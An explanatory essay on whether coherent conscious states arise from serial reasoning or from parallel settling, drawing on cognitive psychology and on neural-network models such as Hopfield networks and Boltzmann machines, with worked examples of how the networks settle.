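# Serial Reasoning or Parallel Settling: What Produces Coherent Conscious States

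## The question and the terms it uses

A waking person is usually conscious of one consistent scene or thought at a time, although a great many brain cells are active at once. Psychologists, philosophers and people who build neural networks disagree about what produces this state. On the settling view, it arises when many interdependent elements adjust together until they are consistent with one another. On the serial view, it results from a sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before.

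Reading a sentence looks like settling. Nearly all common words have more than one meaning, as the entry on word meaning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and "bark" can be the noise of a dog or the skin of a tree. Yet anyone who reads "The tree had an unusual bark" takes in the sentence as a whole, and few readers notice that a dog was ever a possibility. (The example comes from *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, a study of how listeners choose among meanings.)

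The psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out in *Of 2 Minds* that people see immediately that 17 × 24 is a multiplication and that neither 123 nor 12,609 can be the answer, but they cannot rule out 568 without doing some work. Working out the answer takes several steps. One way is to multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, remember that, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two to get 408. Kahneman counts understanding a simple sentence among the things people cannot stop themselves from doing, whereas they can choose not to do the multiplication.

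Settling "as a whole" can still take time. In *Distinctive Human Dynamics of Semantic Uncertainty*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2025) played sentences containing ambiguous Chinese words to 33 listeners, who kept their eyes on whichever of four written meanings seemed to fit best at that moment. The researchers measured how far the listeners' choices diverged, on a scale from 0 bits (everyone picks the same meaning) to 2 bits (an even split). The average was 1.83 bits in the first half of a sentence, 1.49 in the second half and 0.97 in the five seconds afterwards. Agreement therefore built up gradually across the group, but this smooth change could come from individuals who each switched abruptly at a different moment. Some sentences also require a second step. Most people who read "He noticed the bark from the old tree" first think of a dog's bark and then have to revise.

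### Contents, access and experience

A conscious content is what a person is conscious of at a given moment, such as a face or a thought. In their review of the field, *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) distinguish contents from the level of consciousness, which differs between being awake, in dreamless sleep and in a coma. The dispute over whether serial reasoning or parallel settling produces coherent conscious states is about contents.

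The philosopher Ned Block, in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), also distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, and most later writers have adopted the distinction. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Block's example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block holds that the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation, but the distinction matters here either way, because nearly every experiment on how contents form measures what people can report or act on.

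A coherent state is one whose parts are consistent with each other, so that they make up one scene or one interpretation. Coherence differs from unity, which means that the parts belong to the same experience. Someone watching a badly dubbed film has a unified experience with poor coherence. The words they hear do not match the lips they see, and the mismatch is irritating because both are part of the same experience. Two people looking at a chessboard from opposite sides have states that are consistent with each other but not unified, because they belong to two experiences.

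Theories of consciousness have not always separated coherence from unity. The psychologist Bernard Baars (1988), in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, gave conscious representations two marks, internal consistency and wide distribution through the brain. The philosopher Paul Thagard at first left coherence implicit in his account of unity and made it a separate mechanism only in a newer version, according to Closer To Truth's *Thagard's Neural Representation, Binding, Coherence, Competition*. Because the two are distinct, the settling view can explain coherence by describing a process that makes parts agree, but it needs a further argument to show that this process also explains why the parts belong to one subject.

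### Settling and steps

A constraint is a relation that makes two elements of an interpretation support or exclude each other, often by degrees. For example, the word "tree" supports one meaning of "bark", and the two meanings of "bark" exclude each other. Settling, also called relaxation, is a process in which many units repeatedly adjust to one another until none of them changes. The resulting pattern is a stable state, or attractor. Rodd (2020) applies this idea to reading in *Settling Into Semantic Space*. In this account, familiar word meanings are stable states, and many kinds of cues influence which one the reader's system settles into.

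In a serial process, each step needs the result of the step before it. In a parallel process, several operations go on at the same time, though they may finish at different times. Experimental psychologists often use "serial" more loosely. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) defines it to mean that work on one item begins only when work on the previous item is complete. Someone who stuffs envelopes one after another is serial by this definition, but no envelope needs the result of the one before, and ten people could do the job at once. An experiment showing that people handle items one at a time therefore doesn't show that any step depended on an earlier one.

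### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions, which have different rival answers.

The two views differ on how a single content forms. On the serial view, understanding passes through stages, from letters to words to grammar to meaning, and each stage finishes before passing its result to the next. On the settling view, meaning also influences the words and letters, and all of them reach a stable state together.

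The serial view is strongest when explaining how one content follows another, since nobody arrives at 408 without intermediate results such as 340 and 68. It also draws support from theories in which a limited-capacity global workspace makes one content at a time available to the rest of the brain. A defender of settling can answer that each new thought is another settling, set off by a change in the input.

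The common hybrid answers these two questions differently. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a founding text of neural-network psychology, Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) proposed that "consciousness consists of a sequence of interpretations", each of them a stable state. They supposed that a network takes a few tenths of a second to settle and then stays in that state for about half a second. Anything that takes a person less than half a second would then be essentially parallel, and anything that takes several seconds would be a series of settlings. These times were rough guesses, not measurements. Still, the proposal shows that someone can consistently hold that each content forms by settling and that contents follow one another in steps, so the multiplication example alone is no evidence against settling.

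Views differ on whether the way a state is produced matters to experience at all. Computational functionalists hold that a system can be made of anything, provided it performs the right computations. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) describes this as the dominant view in artificial intelligence. The view leaves open how detailed the match in computations must be. Block thinks it at least conceivable that a robot could be computationally identical to a person and have no phenomenal consciousness, though he grants that this claim is very controversial. Others hold that experience depends on causal organisation, meaning which parts of a system act on which others and when.

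### What a serial computer can do

An ordinary serial computer can simulate any settling network one unit at a time, so the dispute cannot be about what each kind of process can compute.

A computer that works on one unit at a time can reproduce a network of 1,000 units that all adjust at the same moment. It keeps a list of the units' current values, works out the new value of unit 1 from that list, and writes it on a second list. It then does the same for unit 2, and so on. After unit 1,000, the second list replaces the first and the next round begins. Each round produces exactly the same values as simultaneous adjustment. If the units change continuously instead of in rounds, the computer can approximate their values as closely as needed by using very short time slices.

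Suppose the network settles in 20 rounds, with the computer making 20,000 updates one after another. Within a round, no unit's new value depends on another unit's new value, so a thousand processors could have carried out each round in a single step. The rounds themselves must run in order, because each starts from the values that the last one left. The important difference between processes is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for an earlier one, which can be far shorter than the total number of steps.

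By that measure, the multiplication is less serial than it feels. Two people could work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 at the same time, because neither product depends on the other. Only the addition requires earlier results. Part of the step-by-step character that Kahneman describes therefore comes from the person doing the calculation rather than from the calculation itself.

Other problems may have long chains that no rearrangement can shorten. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that these include mathematical question answering and simulating many interacting bodies. It adds, however, that a parallel method may still handle most cases in practice, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough.

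Settling is also partly serial, since it proceeds in rounds, but it differs from serial reasoning in its intermediate results. The first step of the multiplication gives a person 340, a finished result they can write down or tell someone else. After round 7 of 20, the network has only a blurred version of the whole interpretation, which does not yet answer anything.

A crossword shows how mutual constraint and one-by-one production can go together. Suppose a corner of the grid has three four-letter entries. The across entry is part of a tree, and the solver is considering LEAF, ROOT and BARK. A bird, either LARK or ROOK, runs down from its first letter, and an amphibian, either FROG or TOAD, runs down from its last. LEAF fits with LARK and FROG, ROOT fits with ROOK and TOAD, and BARK fits with none of them. No entry can be judged correct alone, because the entries support one another, and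 the corner has exactly two coherent states. The solver still writes the words in one at a time. Solvers who begin with FROG and solvers who begin with LARK finish with the same corner, and the order in which they write the words does not reveal how the words came to mind.

The crossword also shows why simulation leaves the question about experience open. The units in a settling network act on one another directly, whereas in the computer a single device updates each unit in turn, just as a single pencil fills in each crossword entry. The network and the computer reach the same final state through different causal organisations, and philosophers disagree about whether that difference could matter to experience.

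### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the content settles | If steps produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | It seems to arrive whole; slow settling feels unclear | People can name intermediate results in order |
| Reaction times | Conflict between constraints slows the response | Each additional dependent step adds time |
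| Brain activity | Many areas influence one another and converge on a stable pattern | Distinct stages follow one another in a fixed order |
| Errors in long reasoning | The answer hangs together and is wrong as a whole | One early slip spoils everything that depends on it |

Reports are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the easiest to over-interpret because people can report only what they have access to. A rapid series of unconscious steps would also seem to produce its result all at once. Rumelhart and colleagues made a more distinctive prediction. They identified the contents of consciousness with network activity averaged over a few hundred milliseconds, and inferred that unusually slow settling should give a "fuzzy" impression because the average would then blend several patterns.

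Serial and parallel searches can both produce response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items. Saul Sternberg found this pattern in 1966 when people searched a short memorised list, and for decades many psychologists took it as a sure sign of serial search. Townsend explains that a parallel search can produce it too when the items share a limited capacity. It is safer to infer parallel processing from response times that stay flat as items are added, which are good evidence for it under suitable conditions.

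Better tests use cases where simple serial and parallel models predict opposite results. In *Negative effects of redundant targets*, White, Palmer and colleagues (2026) showed people either one target word or two. Two targets should bring a faster response if the words race in parallel, but a slower one if people identify one word at a time, because they sometimes misjudge the first word and answer correctly only after reaching the second. Judgements of colour were faster with two targets, which rules out the standard serial model for colour. Judgements of meaning were slower, which fits the serial model but also some parallel models with limited capacity. Even a clear serial result would show serial processing only in Townsend's looser sense, since judging one word doesn't depend on the result of judging the other.

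Much research using brain recordings has focused on ignition, the sudden, self-amplifying spread of activity that is said to mark a content's entry into the global workspace. Cleeremans and colleagues report that researchers have linked ignition to changes about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, and they list stable activity patterns as another candidate sign of consciousness. Neither sign distinguishes the two views. Defenders of settling can describe ignition as a network falling into a stable state, while defenders of steps can describe it as the moment when one content takes the only available place. Activity before ignition is more useful for distinguishing them, because if contents settle, later areas should change the activity of earlier areas before either becomes stable.

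Errors in long reasoning mostly affect how contents follow one another. Someone who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, makes independent mistakes and never checks will complete a chain of 50 dependent steps correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. Settling can go wrong even when its contents fit together. A crossword solver who is sure of TOAD when the answer is FROG will go on to write ROOT and ROOK, and all three entries will fit.

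## How a network settles into a consistent state

A settling network can reach a state in which its units agree with one another, much as crossing words agree in a crossword, but with nobody checking the fit. Each unit adds up the influences of the other units and switches on or off accordingly. The physicist John Hopfield proved in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) that, under certain conditions, such a network always comes to rest. Whether it comes to rest in a state that makes sense depends on its connections, its input and sometimes luck.

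### Goodness and the rule for each unit

In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton illustrates the idea with a line drawing of a solid object. A line on paper could depict many different edges in space, because the drawing does not show how far away each end is. Hinton imagines a network with one unit for every possible line and one for every possible edge. An active line unit excites all the edge units that could account for the line. Those edge units inhibit one another, since a viewer can see only one of the edges at a time. Units for edges that meet in space excite each other, and the excitation is strong if the edges meet at right angles. An interpretation of the drawing is a set of edge units that are active together.

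A single number, the goodness G, measures how well a state of the network satisfies its constraints:

G = Σ w_ij s_i s_j + Σ e_i s_i

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, w_ij is the weight of the connection between units i and j, and e_i is unit i's input from outside the network. The first sum counts each pair of units once. A pair contributes only when both units are on, so G is the sum of the weights between active units plus the external inputs to those units. Physicists prefer to use energy, which is −G, so energy falls as goodness rises.

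Each weight expresses a constraint, positive for support and negative for exclusion. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) calls these constraints weak, because a state that breaks one is penalized but remains possible. Crossword constraints are strong, since a letter either fits or doesn't. Weak constraints work better for interpreting images, because even the best interpretation often breaks a few of them.

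To decide whether to be on or off, a unit needs only its net input, which is its outside input plus the weights from all the units that are currently on:

net_i = e_i + Σ w_ij s_j

The unit switches on if this number is positive, switches off if it is negative, and stays as it is if it is zero.

### Why the network has to stop

Suppose the weights are symmetric, so that unit i affects unit j as strongly as j affects i, and that units change one at a time. When unit k switches on, only the terms of G that contain s_k change, and together they add k's net input, net_k, to G. Switching k off subtracts net_k. Since a unit switches on only when its net input is positive and off only when it is negative, every change raises G.

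If every change raises a network's goodness, the network can never return to a state it has left. A network of n on/off units has only 2^n possible states, so the changes must eventually stop. The network is then in a stable state, where every unit already has the value its net input would give it.

No unit computes G or has any information about the whole state beyond its own net input, yet the local rule increases a global measure of consistency. Settling is attractive as an explanation of coherence mainly because it needs no central process to inspect the parts and make them agree.

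### Two readings of one drawing

A network of four units is small enough to check by hand. Units a1 and a2 represent two parts of one interpretation of a drawing, and b1 and b2 represent two parts of a rival interpretation. The connection weight is +2 between a1 and a2 and between b1 and b2, and −1.5 between every a unit and every b unit. The drawing gives an input of 1 to a1, 0.5 to b2, and 0 to a2 and b1.

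If only a1 and a2 are on, G is 2 + 1 = 3. Both units have positive net inputs (3 and 2), while b1 and b2 have negative ones (−3 and −2.5), so nothing changes. If only b1 and b2 are on, G is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and this state is stable too.

None of the other fourteen states is stable. When every unit is off, the drawing switches on a1 or b2. When a single unit is on, its partner receives at least 2 and switches on. When one unit from each reading is on, each receives −1.5 from the other and at most 1 from the drawing, so both tend to switch off. When three units are on, the one whose partner is off receives −3 from the other two and tends to switch off. When all four are on, a2 receives 2 − 3 = −1 and tends to switch off.

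When the network starts in the mixed state {a1, b2}, the outcome depends entirely on which unit changes first. The goodness of this state is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and any of the four units would change if updated.

| First unit to change | Its net input | State after the change | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 switches off | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | {b2}, G = 0.5 | {b1, b2}, G = 2.5 |
| a2 switches on | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | {a1, a2, b2}, G = 0.5 | {a1, a2}, G = 3 |
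| b1 switches on | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | {a1, b1, b2}, G = 0.5 | {b1, b2}, G = 2.5 |
| b2 switches off | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | {a1}, G = 1 | {a1, a2}, G = 3 |

If chance picks the first unit, each reading wins half the time, although the first reading fits the drawing better.

The same starting point shows why the proof requires units to change one at a time. If all four change at once, {a1, b2} becomes {a2, b1}. All four then change back in the next round, and the network alternates between these two incoherent states forever. According to *Optimization of Quadratic Forms* (2012), a symmetric network whose units all update together always ends in either a stable state or a two-state cycle like this one.

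On the settling view, it is therefore neither necessary nor desirable for all the brain's cells to change in step. Hopfield's units update at random times, each at the same average rate, without a clock to coordinate them. He argued that this was also more realistic, because there was no evidence that nerve cells are synchronized across the brain. The process is parallel in the sense that no unit has to wait for its turn, even though two units rarely change at exactly the same instant.

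Stability does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose the network is in the state {b1, b2} and the input to a1 rises from 1 to 3.5. The net input of a1 becomes 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so a1 switches on. The net inputs of b1 and b2 are still positive, and that of a2 is negative. The network therefore stays in {a1, b1, b2}, a stable mixture of both readings.

Rumelhart and colleagues found the same thing in a larger network for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that people see facing one way and then the other. Their network has eight units for each reading, one per corner. Each unit supports its three neighbours in the same reading and inhibits two competitors in the other. The 16 units have 65,536 possible on/off states, but with weak input the network almost always settled into one of the two normal readings. With strong input it occasionally settled into an impossible cube with two front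 faces. Rumelhart and colleagues offered the network as an illustration rather than a serious account of how people see the cube, but it shows that settling produces coherent states only when the constraints between the parts are strong enough to override the input.

### Noise and the better reading

A network that only ever climbs will stay in {b1, b2} once it gets there, although {a1, a2} is better. Ackley and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the units unreliable. In their network, which they called a Boltzmann machine after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a unit switches on with probability

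p = 1 / (1 + e^(−net/T))

The number T acts like a temperature. A unit with a large positive net input is almost certain to be on, and a unit with a net input of zero is on half the time. At a high temperature the units behave almost at random, and as it approaches zero they follow the original rule.

After running for long enough, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(G/T). At temperature 1, the first reading is therefore e^(3 − 2.5) = e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the second. Neither the starting state nor the order of updates affects this ratio. The network spends about 42 per cent of its time in the first reading, 26 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the other fourteen states.

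Cooling the network to a temperature of 0.25 makes it settle much more decisively. It then spends 88 per cent of its time in the first reading, 12 per cent in the second and less than 0.1 per cent anywhere else, but it takes much longer to reach this balance. In the first reading, a2 has a net input of 2, so at temperature 1 each update has a 12 per cent chance of switching it off. At 0.25 the chance is about 1 in 3,000, and a network that began in the wrong reading would stay there for a long time.

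The usual compromise is annealing, in which the network starts at a high temperature and cools slowly. It first finds a good region of states and then a good state within that region. Ackley and colleagues point out that annealing will fail when the best state is isolated, with few nearby states that are almost as good. In that case, nothing draws the network towards the best state at high temperature.

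As Hinton stresses, a noisy network at a fixed temperature never stops changing. It settles only in the sense that the probabilities of its states become constant. A stable state is one the network tends to stay in but can leave even if the input doesn't change.

### A network that fills in rooms

The chapter in which Rumelhart and colleagues described consciousness as a sequence of interpretations also contains a larger demonstration, based on what people know about rooms. They chose 40 descriptors, including "oven", "bed", "sofa", "window" and five sizes from very small to very large. They asked two people to imagine an office and say whether each descriptor applied to it. They did the same for living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and repeated the process until they had 16 rooms of each type, or 80 in all.

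The weights came directly from these answers. For two descriptors i and j, the formula was

w_ij = ln [ P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only i) × P(only j)) ]

Suppose 15 of the 80 rooms had both an oven and a refrigerator, 63 had neither, one had only an oven and one had only a refrigerator. The weight would be ln(15 × 63), or about 6.9, a strong positive connection. Two descriptors that occurred independently would get a weight of zero, and two that rarely occurred together would get a negative weight. Each unit also had a constant input, which was negative if its descriptor applied to fewer than half of the rooms.

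Rumelhart and colleagues kept "ceiling" and one other descriptor switched on and let the rest of the network settle. With "oven" on, the network weakly added a coffee cup, then a sink and a refrigerator, then the size "small", and then a toaster and a coffee pot. It ended with a complete kitchen, including a stove, cupboards, a clock, a telephone and a window with drapes. With "bed" on, it filled in a typical medium-sized bedroom. The 40 units have about a trillion possible on/off states, but all of these runs ended in one of five, one for each type of room.

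The fixed descriptor determines which of the five states the network settles into, because it changes which states the network can reach by steadily increasing goodness. With "bed" held on, goodness rises all the way from the starting state to the bedroom, but the route to the kitchen passes through states of lower goodness. With "oven" held on, the reverse is true.

When Rumelhart and colleagues held both "bed" and "sofa" on, the network produced a large, fancy bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. Adding the sofa changed several other things at once, including the size of the room. A fixed bedroom template with a blank for extra furniture would not do this unless someone had written in a rule connecting sofas with size and fireplaces. The network has only weights between pairs of descriptors, not templates, and it settles into the room that best satisfies those weights.

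The demonstration is weaker as evidence about people. Rumelhart and colleagues did not intend it as a formal experiment, and they adjusted the data slightly to illustrate certain points. They collected descriptions of five types of room, so the network's five main stable states are unsurprising. Some of the imagined bedrooms may also have had sofas, in which case the fancy bedroom would reflect the data more than an ability to invent new combinations.

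A unit comes on when the sum of all its influences becomes positive, and many different combinations of active units can make it positive. The size "small" therefore does not depend on the sink in the way that 408 depends on 340 and 68, even though the order of events in the kitchen run looks a little like inferring the sink from the oven and the size of the room from both.

### From stereo vision to harmony theory

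The idea of computing by settling is older than Hopfield's proof. Marr and Poggio applied it to depth perception in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (1976). The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the shift in an object's position between them indicates how far away it is. To measure the shift, the visual system must match each dot in the left image to the corresponding dot in the right. With four similar dots in each image, there are 16 possible matches, and only four are correct.

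Marr and Poggio used two facts about the physical world to narrow the choice. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have only one match. Surfaces are mostly smooth, so neighbouring dots should usually have similar shifts. They gave the network a cell for every possible match, with inhibition between cells that would give the same dot two matches and excitation between neighbouring cells with the same shift. With suitable settings, the stable states are exactly those that obey both rules. The network succeeded with pairs of images that each look like random dots and reveal a shape in depth only when combined. Marr and Poggio held that a single round of local operations could not solve the problem satisfactorily, because the cells have to keep influencing one another. They left open whether the brain uses a method of this kind.

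Hopfield used settling to recall memories. His rule stores a pattern by raising the weight between units that are in the same state in that pattern and lowering it between units that are in different states. The pattern then usually becomes a stable state, and the network can recover all of it from a part. Sompolinsky (1988) credits William Little with first pointing out the analogy with physics, in 1974, and Hopfield with showing that symmetric networks behave like certain magnetic materials.

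Boltzmann machines added a way to learn the weights. In one phase, an image holds some units fixed while the network settles, and connections between units that are on together become slightly stronger. In the other phase, the network runs without an image, and connections between units that are on together become slightly weaker. Over many repetitions, the patterns the network produces by itself come to resemble the images it receives. Unlike the room network, a Boltzmann machine can also have hidden units, which receive no outside input and can come to represent unlabelled causes. Some constraints require hidden units. For instance, the rule that an even number of three units must be on cannot be expressed as constraints between pairs of those units.

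Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, made consistency the central principle of a general theory of thought, and called goodness harmony. His example is a diner who gets a headache in an expensive restaurant and asks the waitress for an aspirin, without having a ready-made plan for headaches in restaurants. In Smolensky's account, small fragments of knowledge about restaurants and headaches become active together because they are consistent with the situation and with one another, and they form a new plan. He extended the account to intuitive problem-solving in physics, but reserved symbols and logic for the few cases where people reason explicitly. Harmony theory dealt only with static situations, and Smolensky noted that it would need to be extended to cover events that unfold over time.

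His proposed machine also let many units change at once without the network falling into cycles. It has two layers, one for features of the situation and one for fragments of knowledge, with connections only between the layers. Units in the same layer don't affect each other, so they can all update simultaneously, and then the other layer does the same. Hinton's later restricted Boltzmann machines used the same design. Stacks of them helped make deep learning work between 2006 and 2011, until researchers found other ways to prepare feedforward networks for training. Researchers abandoned the stacks for engineering reasons, which are not evidence about whether brains settle.

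### The limits of settling

Local maxima are the most familiar problem. A state such as {b1, b2} is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall, and a network without noise cannot leave it. This is useful for memory, because each local maximum can hold a different memory, but it also means that a network interpreting an input can settle on a consistent reading that is not the best one available.

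Some local maxima correspond to nothing useful. When Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states, about 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored memory, 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended close to a stored memory. Storing too many memories makes recall less accurate. In a network of 100 units, recall was almost perfect with five memories, but with 15 only about half were recalled with few errors.

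Without symmetric weights, a network is not guaranteed to converge. Suppose unit x copies unit y, while y does the opposite of x. If both start off, y switches on, x switches on, y switches off, x switches off, and the cycle begins again. Connections between nerve cells run in one direction, and nothing ensures an equally strong connection back, so the proof does not apply directly to the brain.

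In practice, the lack of symmetry may matter less than this example suggests. Hopfield also tested networks of 30 units in which the weights in the two directions were unrelated random numbers. Most runs ended in a stable state. A few alternated between two states, and others wandered among states close to one another. Symmetric weights can also express constraints that look one-sided. Ackley and colleagues give the example of "if A, then B", with a penalty of 2 for breaking it. An input of −2 to A and a weight of +2 between A and B produce this penalty only when A is on and B is off.

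Finding the best state can be extremely hard. Max-Cut, for example, is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. A settling network can represent this problem exactly, with one unit for each point. For every link of weight w, the two units it joins get a connection of −2w, and each receives an extra input of w. A link then adds w to G when exactly one of its two units is on, and nothing otherwise, so the state with the highest G gives the best division. Max-Cut is NP-hard, so, as *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) explains, there is probably no efficient method that solves every case.

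Even reaching a local maximum can take a very long time. According to *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019), in some networks the number of one-at-a-time changes grows exponentially with size, whatever order the units change in. So although a network is guaranteed to stop eventually, it may not stop within the few tenths of a second that an account of perception would need.

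These worst cases may be rare. *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) proves that if every unit is connected to every other and the weights contain a little random noise, the number of changes very probably stays below a bound that grows roughly as the fifteenth power of the number of units. That is far better than exponential growth for very large networks, but the bound is too loose to be useful for small ones. For 40 units, it is about 10^24 changes even without its other factors, whereas the network has only about 10^12 states. The hardness of finding the best state does not favour serial reasoning either, since it applies to any method. A person or machine working step by step would also usually have to accept a good answer rather than the best one.

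The room network also has difficulty when a scene contains two things of the same type. It has one unit for "bed", which is on or off, so a room with two beds produces the same state as a room with one. Suppose the network also had units for "red" and "blue". A room with a red bed and a blue sofa would switch on the same four units as a room with a blue bed and a red sofa. The network would settle on a consistent set of descriptors but would not represent which colour belongs to which piece of furniture.

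Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that a more realistic network would represent a television by a pattern across many units, so that it could distinguish one kind of television from another. Two televisions in one room would still produce two patterns on the same units, and the patterns would blend. One remedy is a separate set of units for each place where an object might be. Marr and Poggio's network has a separate cell for every position and shift, and the Necker cube network has separate units for every corner. But the number of units then grows with the number of places, and the information about televisions has to be available at each place. Another remedy is to use the same units for one object after another. The network would still settle on each object in parallel, but it would need a way to store the first result while it settled on the next.

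## The argument that conscious contents are settled states

Like the stable states of a network, conscious contents are usually coherent and last for a while before others replace them. Since the 1980s several psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that conscious contents are states into which networks in the brain have settled. The argument has four steps:

1. Conscious contents are coherent, and each lasts for an appreciable fraction of a second.
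2. Nerve cells are too slow to carry out a long serial program in the half-second or less that a person needs to recognise a scene.
3. A network of slow units can settle into a coherent, lasting state within that time.
4. Conscious contents are therefore the states that networks settle into.

The last step does not follow deductively, because two things can share properties without being the same thing. The argument therefore works only if settling explains the coherence and duration of contents better than rival explanations do. The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that every conscious content is a settled state, which allows for unconscious settling, or that every settled state is also conscious, which is a much stronger claim.

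### A hundred steps in half a second

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gave the second premise its best-known form in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A nerve cell needs a few milliseconds to respond to its input, and people can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds. If each step takes 5 milliseconds and the whole task takes 500, there is time for only 100 steps in a row. Programs that attempted similar tasks at the time needed millions of steps.

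The limit applies only to dependent steps, since a million cells working in parallel could perform 100 million operations in the same time. It therefore rules out an ordinary serial program built from single-cell steps, but two alternatives to settling remain. A feedforward network with ten layers would finish in 50 milliseconds without settling. A serial process of perhaps five 100-millisecond stages would also be fast enough, provided that many cells worked in parallel within each stage. The limit also does not apply to thoughts that take several seconds.

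Settling must also finish within the half-second limit. A network that needs 20 rounds takes 100 milliseconds if each round lasts 5 milliseconds, but it takes the full half-second if each round lasts 25 milliseconds because signals have to travel between distant areas. Some networks need an enormous number of changes before they stop, so the third premise is true only of networks that settle quickly. Defenders of the argument need evidence that the brain's networks do.

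The first premise is roughly right, with exceptions such as the experience of watching a badly dubbed film. It is uncertain how long a content lasts, and theorists who identify contents with settled states give estimates that differ about tenfold.

### Keeping the stream moving

The 1986 account by Rumelhart and colleagues treats consciousness as a sequence of stable interpretations, each lasting about half a second. The contents of consciousness depend on a large subset of the brain's units. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a given set of units can hold only one pattern at a time, so contents have to follow one another even though the units all work in parallel. The account therefore needs no central processor to explain why thought proceeds one content at a time.

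One difficulty is that a settled network stays the same unless its input changes. A person in a dark, silent room would then have one thought and keep it. Rumelhart and colleagues respond by adding feedback. In a board game, a player settles on a move, the opponent replies, and the new position makes the player's network settle again. A second network can learn to predict what would happen after each move. If its predictions replace the real board as input, the system can run through a game in imagination. Rumelhart and colleagues built a pair of networks that did this for tic-tac-toe.

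They explain inner speech in a similar way. A network puts part of its current interpretation into words and then takes those words as its next input. The words emphasise some aspects of the interpretation and omit others, so the choice of words influences the next thought.

With these loops, each settled state helps to produce the next, so the sequence is strictly serial. This explains how contents can change while the outside world stays the same. The tic-tac-toe example does not explain how a long train of thought stays on course, because a game lasts at most nine moves and its rules limit what can come next.

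### Following a rule and just knowing

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives a different reason why stability matters. The paper distinguishes a conscious rule interpreter from an intuitive processor. The rule interpreter follows explicit instructions one at a time, as a beginner in physics does. These instructions are useful because people can share them, check one another's results and apply them with little experience. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of experts, and satisfies many constraints at once.

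Both run on the same network. Suppose a student has memorised the rule "if there is a square root, square both sides". When the student sees an equation with a square root, the first half of the rule becomes active and the network fills in the second half, as it would complete any other memory from a part of it. The student then uses their command of language to turn the instruction into an action. The network retrieves each rule in parallel, but it must follow the rules in series because it can interpret only one verbal instruction at a time. Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build a network with enough command of language to do this.

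He proposed that the contents of consciousness reflect only patterns that extend over large regions of the network and remain stable for a relatively long time. A rule has to stay active while the network carries it out, which would explain why the beginner is conscious of it. With practice, the network develops connections that lead straight from the situation to the action. The rule then no longer forms a lasting pattern, so the person stops being aware of it.

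This plausibly explains why experts stop noticing the rules they once followed. But a practised pianist still hears the music, and a fluent reader is still conscious of what a sentence means. The intuitive processor handles perception and fluent reading, so fast, parallel processing must often end in a conscious content. Practice seems to remove the intermediate steps from consciousness but not the result.

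### What persistent states are good for

In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness* (1994), Mathis and Mozer made the idea concrete enough to simulate. They assumed that the mind consists of specialised modules for tasks such as recognising objects, reading words or planning movements. Each module first produces a quick estimate in a single feedforward pass. A slower settling process, called cleanup, then moves the estimate towards a well-formed state, meaning one that other modules can interpret. Cleanup has no information about which answer is correct. Mathis and Mozer proposed that a module's output becomes conscious if it persists long enough, but they did not commit to a figure.

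Mathis and Mozer's first simulation added pairs of two-digit numbers in three steps. For 48 + 62, the module should first produce a 0 and a carried 1, then a 1 and another carried 1, and finally the leading 1 of 110. After each step, the partial answer returned to the module as input. A well-formed state had either one digit or a blank in each position. They trained the module on some of the possible sums and tested it on others, with and without cleanup. The module got more of the new sums right with cleanup, regardless of the number of training examples.

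Cleanup helped because small inaccuracies would otherwise build up from step to step. If the module produces a 1 that is only mostly active, cleanup restores it to a full 1 before the next step uses it. Cleanup could not correct a clear 2 in the same place, because 120 is as well formed as 110. During a successful run, the module passed through a series of briefly stable partial answers, much like those a person is aware of when doing the sum.

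In the second simulation, which dealt with choices, a module learned two sequences, ABCD and AEFG, and then received only A. Both B and E became partly active. With cleanup, the module settled on B and went on to produce C and D. Without it, the two sequences blended and the activity degenerated. Similarly, a driver at a junction might reasonably turn left or go straight on, but not steer halfway between the two.

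The third simulation tested how one module affects another. Module A sent its output to module B, which started in a stable state. When Mathis and Mozer held A in a different well-formed state for 50 time steps, B switched to the corresponding state. B did not switch when they held A in that state for only 30 steps, or when A's output was a persistent mixture of two states. A's output therefore had to be both well formed and long-lasting to change B's state.

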